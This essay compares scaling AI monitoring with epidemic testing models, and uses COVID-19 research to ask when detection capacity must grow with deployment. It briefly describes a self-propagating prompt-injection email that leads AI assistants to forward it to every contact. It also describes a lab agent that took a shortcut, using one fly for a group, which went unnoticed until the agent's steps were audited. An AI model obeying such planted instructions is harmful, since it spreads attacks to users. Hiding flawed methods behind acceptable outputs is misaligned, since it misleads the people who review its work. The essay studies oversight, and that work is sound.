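# Must AI monitoring grow as fast as AI deployment? The comparison with epidemic testing

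## What is being compared?

Companies generally keep monitoring their AI systems after deploying them. Staff read samples of conversations, software flags actions that look wrong, outside testers search for failures, and users send complaints. Use of some of these systems has multiplied within a year, which raises the question of whether monitoring has to grow as fast.

Epidemic control suggests that AI monitoring must grow as fast as AI deployment. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Wang and Ma (2020) argued in *Controlling the Hidden Growth of COVID-19* that an outbreak keeps growing unless detection keeps pace with infection, and that control depends on the share of infected people whom testers find, not the number of tests. If AI deployment is like an epidemic, a review team of fixed size will eventually lose control of it. Whether the comparison holds depends on what corresponds to an infection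 in AI deployment.

### Exponential growth and a fixed number of tests

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in every period. *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing* (Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues, 2020) tuned a simulated epidemic to the early growth of COVID-19, which was about 35% a day. At that rate, infections double every 2.3 days. (For a proportional increase of r per day, the doubling time in days is ln 2 / ln(1 + r).) If an outbreak starts with 100 infections and none are ever detected, there are about 820 after one week, 6,700 after two weeks and more than 54,000 after three.

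Suppose the health service can test 1,000 people a day. Scarselli and colleagues set that limit for their simulated population of ten million because it was roughly the largest fraction that any European country was then testing. Assume, generously, that no tests are wasted on healthy people. At the end of the first week, 1,000 tests are enough for every infected person. A week later they cover 15% of the infected, and a week after that less than 2%. This calculation ignores the benefit of isolation, since people who are found early infect fewer others. Still, it shows how a fixed capacity that looked ample can become negligible within two weeks.

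### Copies, interactions and faults

On the AI side of the comparison, a *copy* is one running instance of an AI model. A firm that sells a customer-service assistant may have thousands of copies running at once. These copies have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, but their instructions, tools, memory and tasks can differ. An *interaction* is one exchange or action by a copy that somebody could check, such as an answer to a customer or a refund. N is the number of interactions per day across the whole deployment.

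*Detection capacity*, written C, is the number of interactions people or software can check per day. *Coverage* is the share of interactions they check, C divided by N. If the assistant handles a million interactions a day and the firm can check 10,000, coverage is 1%. If use doubles and the firm adds no reviewers or software, coverage falls to 0.5%.

A *fault* is a property of a system that makes some of its interactions harmful, and the *fault rate*, q, is the share of interactions in which it causes harm. Suppose the assistant misstates the refund rules when a customer mentions a gift card, and this misleads a customer once in 10,000 interactions. Then q is 0.0001, and at a million interactions a day, about 100 customers are misled daily. Because copies of the assistant run on the same weights, they will often all have the same fault at once, which has no close parallel among patients.

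### Monitoring, audit and red-teaming

*Monitoring*, in the narrow sense, means watching use as it happens. Official usage is wider. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) use the term for any measurement of a system after it has gone into at least partial operation. They argue that tests before release are not enough, because they mostly take place in controlled settings and because an AI system can respond differently to the same input on different occasions.

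An *audit* is a later or periodic examination. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) describes algorithmic auditing as the examination of systems against specified standards. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh distinguish "post-hoc auditing", in which people reconstruct an AI agent's actions after it has finished, from real-time monitoring, in which they can still intervene. (An agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans the steps and carries them out with software tools.) Their fieldwork in a biology laboratory gives an example of what an audit can find. Researchers had asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The answer was within the permitted margin, and the team didn't notice a problem until they went back through the agent's steps. The agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to match the group's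 average.

Checking the output and checking the procedure take different amounts of work, so C depends on which check a reviewer has in mind. Checking the procedure can be very slow. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

*Red-teaming* is a deliberate search for failures. Testers pose as attackers or difficult customers and try to make the system cause harm, either before or after release. They make up their own interactions instead of drawing on those of real users, so coverage doesn't measure how well they have done.

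### The argument by analogy

With these terms the argument from epidemics to AI has five steps:

1. In an uncontrolled epidemic, undetected cases multiply.
2. A fixed testing capacity finds a falling share of them.
3. So testing capacity must grow with the number of cases.
4. AI deployment grows exponentially.
5. So the capacity to monitor AI must grow exponentially too.

The first three steps hold under conditions that a little algebra can state exactly. The fourth is well supported as a description of the recent past. Google (2025) put the traffic that customers sent directly to its AI models in the third quarter of 2025 at 7 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) a minute. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, lists the next four quarters: more than 10 billion, 16 billion, 22 billion and nearly 32 billion. Each figure is roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times the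 one before, which is consistent with exponential growth and a doubling time of between five and six months. Hale (2026), in *'Today, the token economy is emerging'*, reported a thousandfold rise in use in China, to more than 140 trillion tokens a day.

Tokens are an imperfect measure of N, because an agent on a long task can use far more of them than a person asking a quick question. Monthly users of Google's Gemini app, a different product from the one behind the token figures, rose by 54% over the same year. Deployment is growing fast by any of these measures, but the rate depends a good deal on which one is used.

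The fourth step of the argument concerns the wrong quantity. Growth in deployment resembles growth of the population, not growth in the number of infected people. If one person in a thousand in a town has a broken wrist and the town doubles in size, the number of broken wrists doubles too, but the proportion stays the same. The hospital will need more plaster, but if its doctors miss half the fractures on Monday, that won't cause extra fractures on Tuesday. Influenza, by contrast, can raise the proportion of sick people even if the town's population isn't growing, and each case that doctors miss can add to the next week's cases.

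Epidemiologists express this with the reproduction number, which *Population-scale testing can suppress the spread of infectious disease* (2021) defines as the expected number of further infections that one infected person causes. An epidemic accelerates when this number is above 1 and collapses when it is below 1. A customer who gets the wrong refund rules from a chatbot does not cause the chatbot to mislead the next customer. The number of harmful interactions per day is q times N. If N doubles and q stays the same, the 100 misled customers become 200.

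The two processes can look identical on a chart, since q times N grows exponentially whenever N does, but detection affects them differently. Finding and isolating an infected person today lowers tomorrow's count. Catching one piece of bad advice helps one customer but doesn't change tomorrow's count unless somebody also repairs the fault.

Counts of AI incidents cannot show which process is at work. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that these counts combine how readily people report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. The paper's comparison of AI systems with pathogens is about measurement. In both cases, investigators have incomplete reports and do not know how many people were exposed.

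Their worked example concerns American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm therefore rose about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, and the fault rate fell from around 60% to around 33%.

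These numbers are rough because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's published figures for its own chatbot to the whole market. When they allowed for the uncertainty, they gave a probability of only 59% to "more exposure, less harm per conversation", 32% to "unclassifiable", and 10% to both rising. They set the share of bad responses at 60% until July 2025, then lowered it to 20% and later to 8%, in line with what OpenAI had reported about successive models. In their estimate, q therefore changes when a developer changes the system, and the number of users has no direct effect on it.

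Self-driving cars offer a second case, with a better denominator, because California requires companies that test them to report their mileage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of incidents in a database of news reports stayed flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while incidents per million miles drifted down. The decline was too weak to rule out chance, and the news reports tracked the state's own collision records poorly, so this is thin evidence that the cars became safer. But it shows no sign of a self-reinforcing rate.

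This removes one reason for believing the fifth step but doesn't refute it. In the self-harm case, the chatbots improved, yet there were still about 1.6 million more bad conversations than the year before, which may be reason enough for more checking. The value of q could also rise, since new users can bring new tasks for which nobody tested the system. If harm spread like an infection, it would grow faster than use. Abraham and colleagues use such growth to identify a phase they call "rapid expansion", but a rising rate doesn't prove contagion. In their data on deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people), the adjusted level of risk jumped in March 2022 and then stayed nearly flat for 43 months. This result is tentative because they had to estimate use from popularity scores for deepfake software, but an uncontrolled epidemic would keep growing after the initial jump.

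### Three jobs of detection

People check AI systems for different purposes, and whether the checking must keep up with use may depend on the purpose.

*Discovery* means learning that a fault exists. For example, a shop's chatbot might tell some customers that they have 60 days to return goods when the limit is 30. A clerk who reads one of these conversations and recognises the mistake has discovered the fault. One example can be enough if somebody recognises the fault in it. In the case of the fruit flies, that took more than reading the answer.

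*Interception* means catching each harmful interaction before it does damage. For example, an AI assistant that pays a firm's invoices may be about to send money to the wrong account. Even if the firm learned of the fault last week, a person or a program still has to stop this payment and each later one that goes wrong. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* calls for more monitoring of this kind, by automated systems that follow an agent's actions as they happen and either halt the agent or alert a person. Its examples of irreversible actions are financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data, and messages already sent.

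*Containment* means stopping harmful behaviour from passing from one copy or agent to another. Suppose an email tells any AI assistant that reads it to forward the message to everyone in the address book. One assistant complies, the recipients' assistants read the message, and some of them comply too. This is *contagion*, in which harmful behaviour in one agent causes harmful behaviour in another. Two chatbots that both promise 60 days because they run on the same faulty instructions are not an example, since neither got the mistake from the other. Passi and Singh mention a milder, related problem, in which one agent passes incomplete information to a second, which then works from it. The first step of the argument requires that harmful interactions help to produce later ones. This happens with the forwarded email, but not with the returns policy or the misdirected payment.

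## When must testing keep pace with an epidemic?

The share of infections that testers need to find depends on how fast the disease spreads.

### The share of infections that testers must find

Wang and Ma follow the number of infected people whom nobody has yet found, here written I, from one day to the next. The *growth rate*, r, is the proportional increase in I per day when testers find nobody. It is a net rate, so it counts new infections minus recoveries and deaths. The *detection probability*, p, is the chance that testers find and isolate a given infected person on a given day. At the end of a day a share 1 − p of the infected people remains undetected, and each of them becomes 1 + r infections by the next day. So

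I tomorrow = I today × (1 − p)(1 + r).

Undetected infections stop growing when (1 − p)(1 + r) is at most 1, or equivalently when p is at least r/(1 + r).

Wang and Ma take the case of a patient who infects 2.5 other people over 14 days, and put r at 2.5/14, or about 0.18. Then p must be at least 0.18/1.18, or about 15%. This is demanding, because testers who find 15% of the remaining infected people every day will, after two weeks, have found about 90% of those who were infected at the start. But 15% is probably too high, because Wang and Ma define r as a net rate and 2.5/14 leaves out recoveries. If one patient in 14 also recovers each day, r is about 0.11 and the required p is about 10%.

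When r is small, r/(1 + r) is close to r itself. Wang and Ma conclude that if ending a lockdown makes r several times larger, p must rise by about the same factor or infections will keep growing. In their strictest lockdown, r is 0.018 and testers need to find 1.8% of infected people a day. The rule is approximate, so a tenfold rise in r, to 0.18, raises that requirement about 8.6 times.

So p has to keep pace with r, the speed of spread, not with I, the number of infected people. If r stays the same, the same p is enough whether a hundred people are infected or a million. Testers need to find a rising number of people each day only if I is rising, and I doesn't rise while p meets the condition.

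Wang and Ma therefore disagreed with press reports that called for a larger absolute number of tests. A steady count of confirmed cases suggests that detection and spread are in balance, but it is a poor guide to the size of an outbreak. A count of 1,000 a day could mean about 6,600 infected people if p is 15%, or 56,500 if p is 1.8%.

Wang and Ma present this as a simple exercise for general education, with no field data behind it. They take r and p as given and assume that testers are equally likely to find a person at any stage of the infection. In practice, late detection prevents far fewer infections than early detection. Siddarth and Weyl (2020), in *Why We Must Test Millions a Day*, a Harvard white paper, considered a policy of testing only people with symptoms. They assumed that symptoms start on the fifth day of a 15-day infection, by which time the patient has already infected 0.83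 others. They also assumed that a fifth of infected people never have symptoms and that the test misses a fifth of the rest. Under these assumptions, the policy finds 64% of infected people, but the average patient still infects about 1.4 others, so the epidemic grows.

### A limit on daily detections

Wang and Ma's condition doesn't cover how a health service can reach the p it needs. Laboratories and staff can find only a limited number of people a day. If that limit is K, p is at most K/I, a ceiling that falls as the outbreak grows.

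Several epidemic models include such a limit. *Formation of spatial patterns in epidemic model with constant removal rate* has treatment remove a fixed number of infected people per unit of time. In the model of Gion and Saito (2021), in *Backward bifurcation of a disease-severity-structured epidemic model with treatment*, removal is proportional to the number of severe cases up to a capacity and constant above it. A simpler calculation is enough to find out when capacity has to grow. It is an idealised illustration, not a published result. Suppose that r is constant, that the service always finds K people a day, and that the disease never runs short of people to infect. Then

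dI/dt = rI − K,

where dI/dt is the change in undetected infections per day. The outbreak adds rI infections and the service removes K, so the outbreak shrinks only if I starts below K/r. This is Wang and Ma's condition again, with K/I in place of p. (Their version moves in daily steps, so its threshold is slightly higher.)

If r = 0.1 and K = 1,000, the threshold is 10,000. An outbreak that starts at 9,000 initially adds 900 infections a day and loses 1,000, and it is over in 23 days. With the same disease and health service, an outbreak that starts at 11,000 initially adds 1,100 a day and loses 1,000, so it grows to about 20,000 after 23 days and about 110,000 after 46.

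The assumption of K detections a day fails near the end of a successful effort, because testing can't find 1,000 infected people when there are only 50. From then on, detections fall along with I, and the outbreak continues to shrink if p is still high enough.

Now suppose that capacity grows at a rate g from its starting value K. If g is below r, the threshold rises to K/(r − g). One infection today becomes many later, so a detection next month cancels less of today's outbreak than a detection now. Discounted at the rate r, as an investor discounts future income, all future detections add up to K/(r − g). The service regains control if this total exceeds the number of infections at the start. If g is at least r, the total has no limit, and the service eventually regains control from any starting size.

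| Growth rate of capacity (g) | Capacity doubles every | Threshold | An outbreak that starts at 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 10,000 | keeps growing, to about 92,000 on day 28 |
| 0.05 | 14 days | 20,000 | peaks at 20,000 on day 14 and ends on day 28 |
| 0.1 | 7 days | none | peaks at about 16,500 on day 5 and ends on day 15 |

An outbreak can take a long time to end. With g = 0.1, one that starts at 30,000 peaks at about 74,000 and ends on day 30, when the service is finding 20,000 people a day. One that starts at 100,000 would peak at 81 million on day 90. Long before then, the disease would have run short of people to infect in most countries, and no real service could have kept expanding for so long.

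Capacity therefore has to grow only if the health service is already behind, with more than K/r infections. The further behind the service is, the faster its capacity must grow, since g must exceed r − K/I. At 15,000 infections, that minimum is 0.033 a day, a third of the disease's growth rate. At 100,000, it is 0.09, nearly the full rate. A service that doesn't know how many people are infected can be sure of catching up only if its capacity grows as fast as the disease.

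Early success also reduces the number of detections needed later. The outbreak that starts at 9,000 infections takes about 23,000 detections to end. If the service waits 12 days, infections reach 30,000, and ending the outbreak takes about 191,000 detections even if capacity grows at 0.1 a day. *On the effectiveness of tracking and testing in SEIR models* reports a similar result from 50 simulated outbreaks. Its track-and-test method had no cap on tests, so it could in principle have tested the whole population, but it typically needed only a moderate number a day.

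Exponential growth in capacity is a generous assumption, because countries' testing capacity early in the pandemic grew linearly or levelled off, according to *Global convergence of COVID-19 basic reproduction number*. With linear growth, there is always a threshold above which an outbreak escapes. If the service in the example can find 50 more people each day than the day before, the threshold rises from 10,000 to 15,000.

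In more detailed models, control also depends on the starting point. *Low case numbers enable long-term stable pandemic control without lockdowns* (Contreras, Dehning and colleagues, 2020) models an epidemic in which health workers have limited capacity to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected. While cases are well below that capacity, the outbreak stays under control with up to 61% of the pre-pandemic level of risky contacts, compared with 42% once cases exceed it. Infections arriving from abroad keep cases from falling to zero, so they settle at a low level. Contreras and colleagues advise keeping a margin below the capacity limit, because simulations of limited testing have a tipping point there and a small rise in contacts or arrivals can otherwise push a stable outbreak past it.

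Gion and Saito reach a stronger result with a model in which severe cases spread the disease only when there are too many of them to treat. When treatment capacity is small enough, a disease with a reproduction number slightly below 1 can die out if it starts with few infections but persist at a high level if it starts with many. The usual rule that an epidemic collapses when this number is below 1 can then fail, because the number describes the first few infections, when everyone who needs treatment can get it.

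### From detections to tests

K is the number of infected people found. The number of tests a health service must buy is K divided by the share of tests that are positive. If 5% are positive, finding 1,000 infected people takes 20,000 tests.

That share depends heavily on whom the service tests. Siddarth and Weyl estimated that with precise contact tracing the United States would need about 11 tests for each case found. Tracing would find three-quarters of cases, at 12.5 tests each. The rest would be people who came forward with symptoms. Siddarth and Weyl expected four of these people to have flu for every one with COVID-19, so each case would take five tests to find. With less precise tracing, based on phone location data, they estimated about 140 tests per case. For roughly 230,000 cases a day, precise tracing would require 2.5 million daily tests and the less precise kind 30 million.

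The share of positive tests also changes as an outbreak grows. *Modeling and Control of Epidemics through Testing Policies* (Niazi, Kibangou and colleagues, 2020) describes this using the "testable population", the group among whom the service distributes its tests. This group includes everyone with an undetected infection, plus some uninfected people, whose number depends on how well the service targets its tests. The number of positive tests per day is the number of tests multiplied by the infected share of this group.

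With a fixed supply of tests, whether p falls as infections rise depends on how the service chooses whom to test. If targeting is perfect, every test finds an infected person, so the number of detections is fixed, as in the calculation above, and p falls. If the service instead tests people at random from the whole population, the share of positive tests doubles when infections double. The same number of tests still finds the same share of infected people, so p doesn't fall.

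Real testing is usually somewhere between the two. *A mechanistic model to assess the effectiveness of test-trace-isolate-and-quarantine* (Heidecke, Fuhrmann and Barbarossa, 2022) gives people with symptoms and traced contacts a much higher chance of a test than everyone else. When few people are infected, this finds them at a high rate. As infections rise, more of these high-priority people need the same tests, so each one's chance of getting a test falls. In this model, the decline is gradual and starts well before the service reaches its limit. Random testing avoids the decline, but its detection rate is low from the start.

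### The smallest number of tests that is enough

In a companion paper, *Effective Testing Policies for Controlling an Epidemic Outbreak* (2021), Niazi and colleagues calculate the smallest daily number of tests that stops an epidemic from growing. It is the testable population multiplied by the growth rate r. With perfect targeting, this is rI tests a day, so K tests a day are enough if I is at most K/r, the same threshold as before.

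They prove that once a service reaches this number, it can hold it constant and infections will not rise again, provided that the disease doesn't start to spread faster and the targeting doesn't get worse. The required number grows exponentially for as long as the service delays. In their model of France, about 147,000 tests a day from 1 March 2020 would have been enough. Undetected infections would have peaked at about 363,000 instead of 6 million, and deaths would have been 74% lower.

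Niazi and colleagues call that number of tests "quite feasible", which seems optimistic. By their count, France carried out about 2 million tests between 24 January and 1 July 2020. At 147,000 a day, it would have done that many in two weeks. The model's early values are also uncertain, because there are no French testing data before 10 March.

They also asked what France could have done with those 2 million tests. In their model, using about 17,000 a day from late January until 20 May lowers deaths by 38%, although the epidemic still grows. Testing can therefore prevent a good deal of harm even when capacity is too small to control an epidemic.

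### Testing everyone

A health service can also give up on targeting and test the whole population again and again. Taipale, Romer and Linnarsson (2020), in *Population-scale testing can suppress the spread of COVID-19*, proposed this, with isolation for those who test positive. For tests given at random, they found that the share of the population tested per day must exceed

γ(R₀s − 1),

where γ is 1 divided by the length of the infectious period in days, R₀ is the reproduction number at the start of the epidemic, and s is the share of people who can still catch the disease. This expression is the growth rate r in another form. The daily number of tests is therefore r times the population, which is what Niazi and colleagues' rule gives when there is no targeting.

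With an infectious period of five days, a reproduction number of 1.5 and nearly everyone still susceptible, the service must test a tenth of the population each day. Taipale and colleagues simulated this, starting with 100 infected people in a population of 100,000. Testing suppressed the epidemic, and 0.03% of the population died, compared with 0.58% without testing. A reproduction number of 2.4, closer to that of COVID-19 without restrictions, raises the requirement to 28% a day, which means testing everyone about every three and a half days.

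Siddarth and Weyl arrived at nearly the same interval with a different calculation. Suppose the service tests everyone every x days. It never finds the 20% of infected people whom the test misses, and each of these infects 2.5 others. It finds the remaining 80% after x/2 days on average, and each of them infects one person every six days until then. Each patient therefore infects an average of 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × x/12 people, or 0.5 + x/15. Siddarth and Weyl wanted this average below 0.75 so that the epidemic would shrink steadily, which requires x to be below 3.75. Testing 330 million Americans that often would take nearly 90 million tests a day. Merely stopping the epidemic's growth would take half as many.

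This calculation does not use the number of infected people. Taipale and colleagues count that as an advantage, because the method works however far the disease has spread, whereas contact tracing can break down once there are too many cases to trace. Siddarth and Weyl call it "an enormous downside", because the service needs as many tests when the disease is rare as when it is common. It uses about 1,250 tests for each infection it finds if one person in a thousand is infected, and about 12,500 if one in ten thousand is.

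The two papers agree on the arithmetic but differ over which situation to plan for. Testing everyone makes most sense if a country is already behind the epidemic, and targeted testing makes most sense otherwise. A country can also combine the two approaches. Peto, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Weekly COVID-19 testing with household quarantine and contact tracing is feasible*, proposed testing everyone weekly until the epidemic ended, then using contact tracing for isolated outbreaks.

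Testing everyone costs about the same throughout an epidemic because the population hardly changes. The closest equivalent for an AI company is to check a constant share of all interactions. Interactions increase as use grows, so the company would have to expand its checking just as fast, even if the fault rate stayed the same.

All these numbers are for controlling an epidemic. A country needs far fewer tests to learn whether an epidemic is growing. *Using random testing in a feedback-control loop to manage a safe exit* (Müller, Derlet and colleagues, 2020) compares the two tasks for Switzerland, which has about 8.5 million people. To contain COVID-19 by testing alone, the country would have had to test everyone every six days, or 1.4 million people a day. It was then testing about 7,000 a day.

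They estimated that 15,000 random tests a day would be enough to measure how fast infections were growing. These would find only about ten infected people a day, but if infections were doubling every three days, the rise would stand out from chance variation within three or four days. The same number of tests would be enough for a much larger country, as long as the disease spread through it fairly evenly, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population.

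## What happens when infections outrun the tests?

Once an outbreak passes the capacity threshold, its growth speeds up. In the earlier example, where r is 0.1 and the health service finds 1,000 people a day (K), undetected infections (I) grow by a proportion r − K/I per day. At 11,000 infections this is 0.9%, which would double the outbreak in 76 days if it stayed constant. At 20,000 it is 5% (14 days), and at 110,000 it is 9% (less than 8 days). Because the proportion rises, the growth is *faster than exponential*. The acceleration is temporary, since the proportion can never exceed r.

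This calculation assumes that the service keeps finding 1,000 people a day as quickly as before. If the service also traces contacts, an overload delays detection as well as making it less likely.

### A simulated epidemic with 1,000 tests a day

Scarselli and colleagues placed their ten million simulated people on a square grid. Every day, each infectious person meets four fixed neighbours, who represent family and close colleagues, and one random stranger. Half of the infected have clear symptoms, so they go into quarantine immediately and take a test. If the result is positive, their four neighbours go into quarantine too and join the queue for tests. The other half have weak symptoms or none. The health service can't trace the random strangers, so it finds these people only if they are neighbours of a known case.

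In the model, distancing and similar measures lower the reproduction number. Without testing, large outbreaks become possible when this number passes 1, and their size increases gradually as it rises further. Testing and tracing raise the threshold to about 2.5, but once the number passes it, the share of the population infected jumps from almost zero to about half.

Scarselli and colleagues explain the jump by comparing two cases. If the reproduction number is 2.3 before testing, then testing and tracing reduce it to just below 1, and the outbreak dies out. If it is 2.7, they reduce it to just above 1. Infections then grow slowly, but eventually there are more suspected cases than tests, which has several effects in turn:

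1. A queue forms, and people with symptoms get their results later.
2. Their neighbours therefore go into quarantine later.
3. Infected neighbours with weak symptoms have more time to infect others.
4. These infections lead to more suspected cases, and the queue gets longer.

The reproduction number climbs back towards 2.7 as this repeats.

Scarselli and colleagues report that the main features were the same with ten times as many tests, and with a supply that rose or fluctuated from day to day, as long as the number of daily tests was far smaller than the population. This fits the mechanism, because the threshold of 2.5 depends on how well testing and tracing work before there is a queue. Extra tests only postpone the queue. If tracing holds growth to 3% a day, ten times as many tests postpone it by about 78 days. At the uncontrolled rate of 35% a day, the delay would be less than 8 days.

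If the supply of tests grew by more than 3% a day, it would stay ahead of the slowed outbreak. So even when good tracing can't stop the epidemic alone, it reduces how fast testing capacity has to grow.

With a reproduction number of 2, testing can contain an outbreak that starts with 100 infected people, but not one that has already reached 10,000. Scarselli and colleagues simulated a 30-day lockdown for the larger outbreak. The lockdown worked if it lowered the reproduction number by more than about 0.5. With a slightly weaker lockdown, suspected cases still outnumbered tests on the last day, and the epidemic accelerated again.

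### How sudden is the jump?

Other models have the same sensitivity. In *Bi-stability of SUDR+K model of epidemics and test kits applied to COVID-19* (2020), a very small change in one parameter is enough to turn an outbreak that almost disappears into one that infects more than half the population.

Whether this is a true jump or only a steep rise depends on how capacity compares with population, according to Börner, Schröder and colleagues (2022), in *Explosive Transitions in Epidemic Dynamics*. In their model, isolation halves the reproduction number until the service reaches its capacity. They worked out what happens in very large populations:

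| As the population grows, capacity | Large outbreaks need a reproduction number above | Size of these outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 1, but are rare below 2 | the same as without isolation |
| grows more slowly | 2 | jumps at once to nearly the same as without isolation |
| grows in proportion | 2 | small at first, with a steep but continuous rise from about 2.3 |

The figure of 2.3 is for a service that can isolate 1% of the population per infectious period.

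With a fixed capacity, large outbreaks are rare because a single case has to multiply by luck before it can overwhelm the service. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and the service can isolate 20 people per infectious period, the chance that one case overwhelms it is about 1 in 940, according to a formula derived by Börner and colleagues. If the service can isolate 100, the chance is less than one in a trillion. Population size doesn't enter the formula, so a modest fixed capacity can protect a country of any size from one imported case. But a larger country will usually have more imported cases, and many at once can overwhelm a service that could easily handle them one by one.

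### Hidden cases and sudden arrivals

*The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (Contreras, Dehning and colleagues, 2021) studies such arrivals in a model of Germany. The model divides infected people into two pools. People in the hidden pool don't know they are infected and behave like everyone else. People in the traced pool are isolated and infect only a fifth as many others. The hidden reproduction number is the average number of people that someone in the hidden pool would infect if never found, so it reflects how much contact people have in ordinary life.

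Control can fail at two tipping points. The first is a hidden reproduction number of about 1.9 (uncertainty range 1.4 to 2.7), above which tracing can't compensate for the amount of contact, even when cases are few. The second is reached when daily cases exceed the number health workers can trace.

To test the second, Contreras and colleagues set the hidden reproduction number at 1.8, just inside the safe range, and added 4,000 infections from abroad, nearly all within a week, to represent German holidaymakers returning from summer vacation. A tracing service that could handle 718 confirmed cases a day contained the outbreak, although case numbers took a long time to settle. With a limit of 470, tracing broke down and the outbreak accelerated.

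Smaller shocks can add up. A service with the larger capacity could handle a single wave of about 3,300 arrivals. When such waves came every six weeks, the second overwhelmed it because cases were still high from the first. When they came every three months, the third wave overwhelmed it.

Control can also fail without any shock. In another simulation, people relaxed their precautions slightly and the hidden reproduction number rose from 1.8 to 2.0. Cases grew slowly for about 100 days, reached the tracing limit and then rose steeply. Nobody's behaviour had changed since the first day, so an official looking for a recent cause of the surge would not have found one.

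Both this model and the grid simulation have a hard limit on capacity. In *A mathematical model to assess the effectiveness of test-trace-isolate-and-quarantine* (Heidecke, Fuhrmann and Barbarossa, 2024), performance declines gradually instead. The simulated Germany has 200,000 tests a day and can quarantine at most 40,000 contacts a day. While cases are few, testing alone can contain an outbreak with a reproduction number of up to 1.34, and adding tracing raises that limit to 1.52.

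These limits are well below the 2.5 of the grid simulation, at least partly because Scarselli and colleagues assume much better detection. In their model, everyone with clear symptoms goes into quarantine immediately, and health workers reach all of a patient's regular contacts. With the settings Heidecke and colleagues chose, testing finds only about 40% of infected people before they recover, typically after several days in which they could infect others. Health workers can then identify at most 65% of the people a patient has infected, and they need two days to reach them. The grid simulation is therefore better evidence that a threshold exists than that it lies at 2.5.

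Heidecke and colleagues call the acceleration in their simulation "only moderate", but it still made late action much less effective. They first cut risky contacts from 60% to 49% of the pre-pandemic level, which was not quite enough to stop the outbreak. They then added either complete tracing, better targeting of tests, or a deeper cut in contacts, to 46%. Any one of these was enough to bring infections slowly down at about 1,500 confirmed cases a day, but none was enough at 20,000. By then, complete tracing made hardly any difference, and only the deeper cut in contacts noticeably slowed the spread.

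They also found that a service that can quickly move staff to the worst-hit regions keeps tracing well for longer than a bigger, less flexible one, but its performance falls more abruptly when it reaches its limit.

### Evidence from real epidemics

Scarselli and colleagues cite Italy's second wave in 2020 as support for their model. Reported cases grew slowly at first and then faster than exponentially. The share of positive tests started to rise in the same period, as it did in their simulation.

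This is weak evidence for the mechanism, because the share of positive tests tends to rise whenever infections grow faster than testing, whatever the cause. Colder weather or more social contact could have sped up the epidemic first and overloaded testing afterwards. Scarselli and colleagues chose Italy because its second wave was especially clear, and they describe the agreement as qualitative. They also acknowledge that the effect is hard to observe, since an overloaded service misses many of the infections that would reveal it.

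*Increased Intensity Of PCR Testing Reduced COVID-19 Transmission Within Countries*, by Rannan-Eliya, Wijemunige and colleagues, makes a broader comparison, covering 173 countries and territories between March and June 2020. After adjustment for other measures, having ten times as many tests per reported case was associated with a 9% lower reproduction number. That was the largest effect of any intervention examined, but it is small next to the differences in the simulations. Slow spread may also explain part of the association, because a country where the disease spreads slowly has fewer cases and so more tests for each of them. The study measured an average effect, so it can't show whether control collapses at a particular limit.

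### When reported cases stop rising

Overloaded testing also distorts the figures that officials use to judge an epidemic. In an essay for the Santa Fe Institute in spring 2020, Van Savage of the UCLA School of Medicine warned that the United States might seem to be "flattening the curve" when it wasn't. The country could run about 150,000 tests a day, mostly on people with symptoms, and about 20% were positive. At that rate, it would report about 30,000 new cases a day whether the true number was stable or growing.

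Savage simulated two epidemics. In one, infections grow exponentially for 160 days. In the other, they grow at the same rate for 125 days and then level off. At the growth rate he chose, the first epidemic ends with about 80 times as many new infections a day as the second. Yet the curve of reported cases looks the same in both and appears to flatten.

This works only if the share of positive tests stays roughly constant. Savage argued that it might, because testers were in effect measuring what proportion of people with coughs and fevers had COVID-19. That is plausible for a while, but not if infections keep multiplying. Suppose that 20% of these patients have COVID-19, and that COVID-19 then becomes ten times as common while other illnesses stay the same. The share rises to 71%, and the country reports about 107,000 cases a day. Reported cases have grown less than fourfold, which badly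 understates the tenfold growth, but the rise in the share of positive tests is a warning sign, and it was visible in Italy's figures.

The reproduction number that officials calculate from reported cases can also mislead them. In the low-case-number model of Contreras and colleagues, this number dips just after the service reaches its limit, because testers are missing more and more infections. The epidemic therefore seems to slow briefly just as control is failing. The number then rises by about 20%.

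In *On the dynamics of the Coronavirus epidemic and the unreported cases*, Navas and Vergara-Hermosilla (2020) recommend a large increase in testing whenever confirmed cases level off just as they reach the most that testers can detect. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if the epidemic itself levelled off at that point. If it has not, undetected infections are growing exponentially while the confirmed count stays flat. If confirmed cases jump once testing increases, the limit on testing caused the plateau.

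Savage proposed raising capacity to 500,000 tests a day, or testing more people at random, since random tests can track an epidemic even if they find few of the cases.

### Acting before the limit

These models support keeping spare testing capacity before a surge, since capacity added later has to catch up with a faster epidemic. They also support measures that slow the spread and so protect the testing system. Scarselli and colleagues recommend locking down before suspected cases outnumber tests, rather than as a last resort.

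Contreras and colleagues used their low-case-number model to estimate how delaying a strict lockdown affects how long it must last. If the lockdown starts as soon as cases pass the tracing limit, a few days can be enough to bring them back below it. If it starts four weeks later, it can still regain control, but it has to last about four weeks, with risky contacts at a quarter of their pre-pandemic level.

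The acceleration depends on contagion, since each missed infection leads to others that must be found with the same supply of tests. A backlog of unreviewed AI actions doesn't raise the fault rate unless one harmful action causes another.

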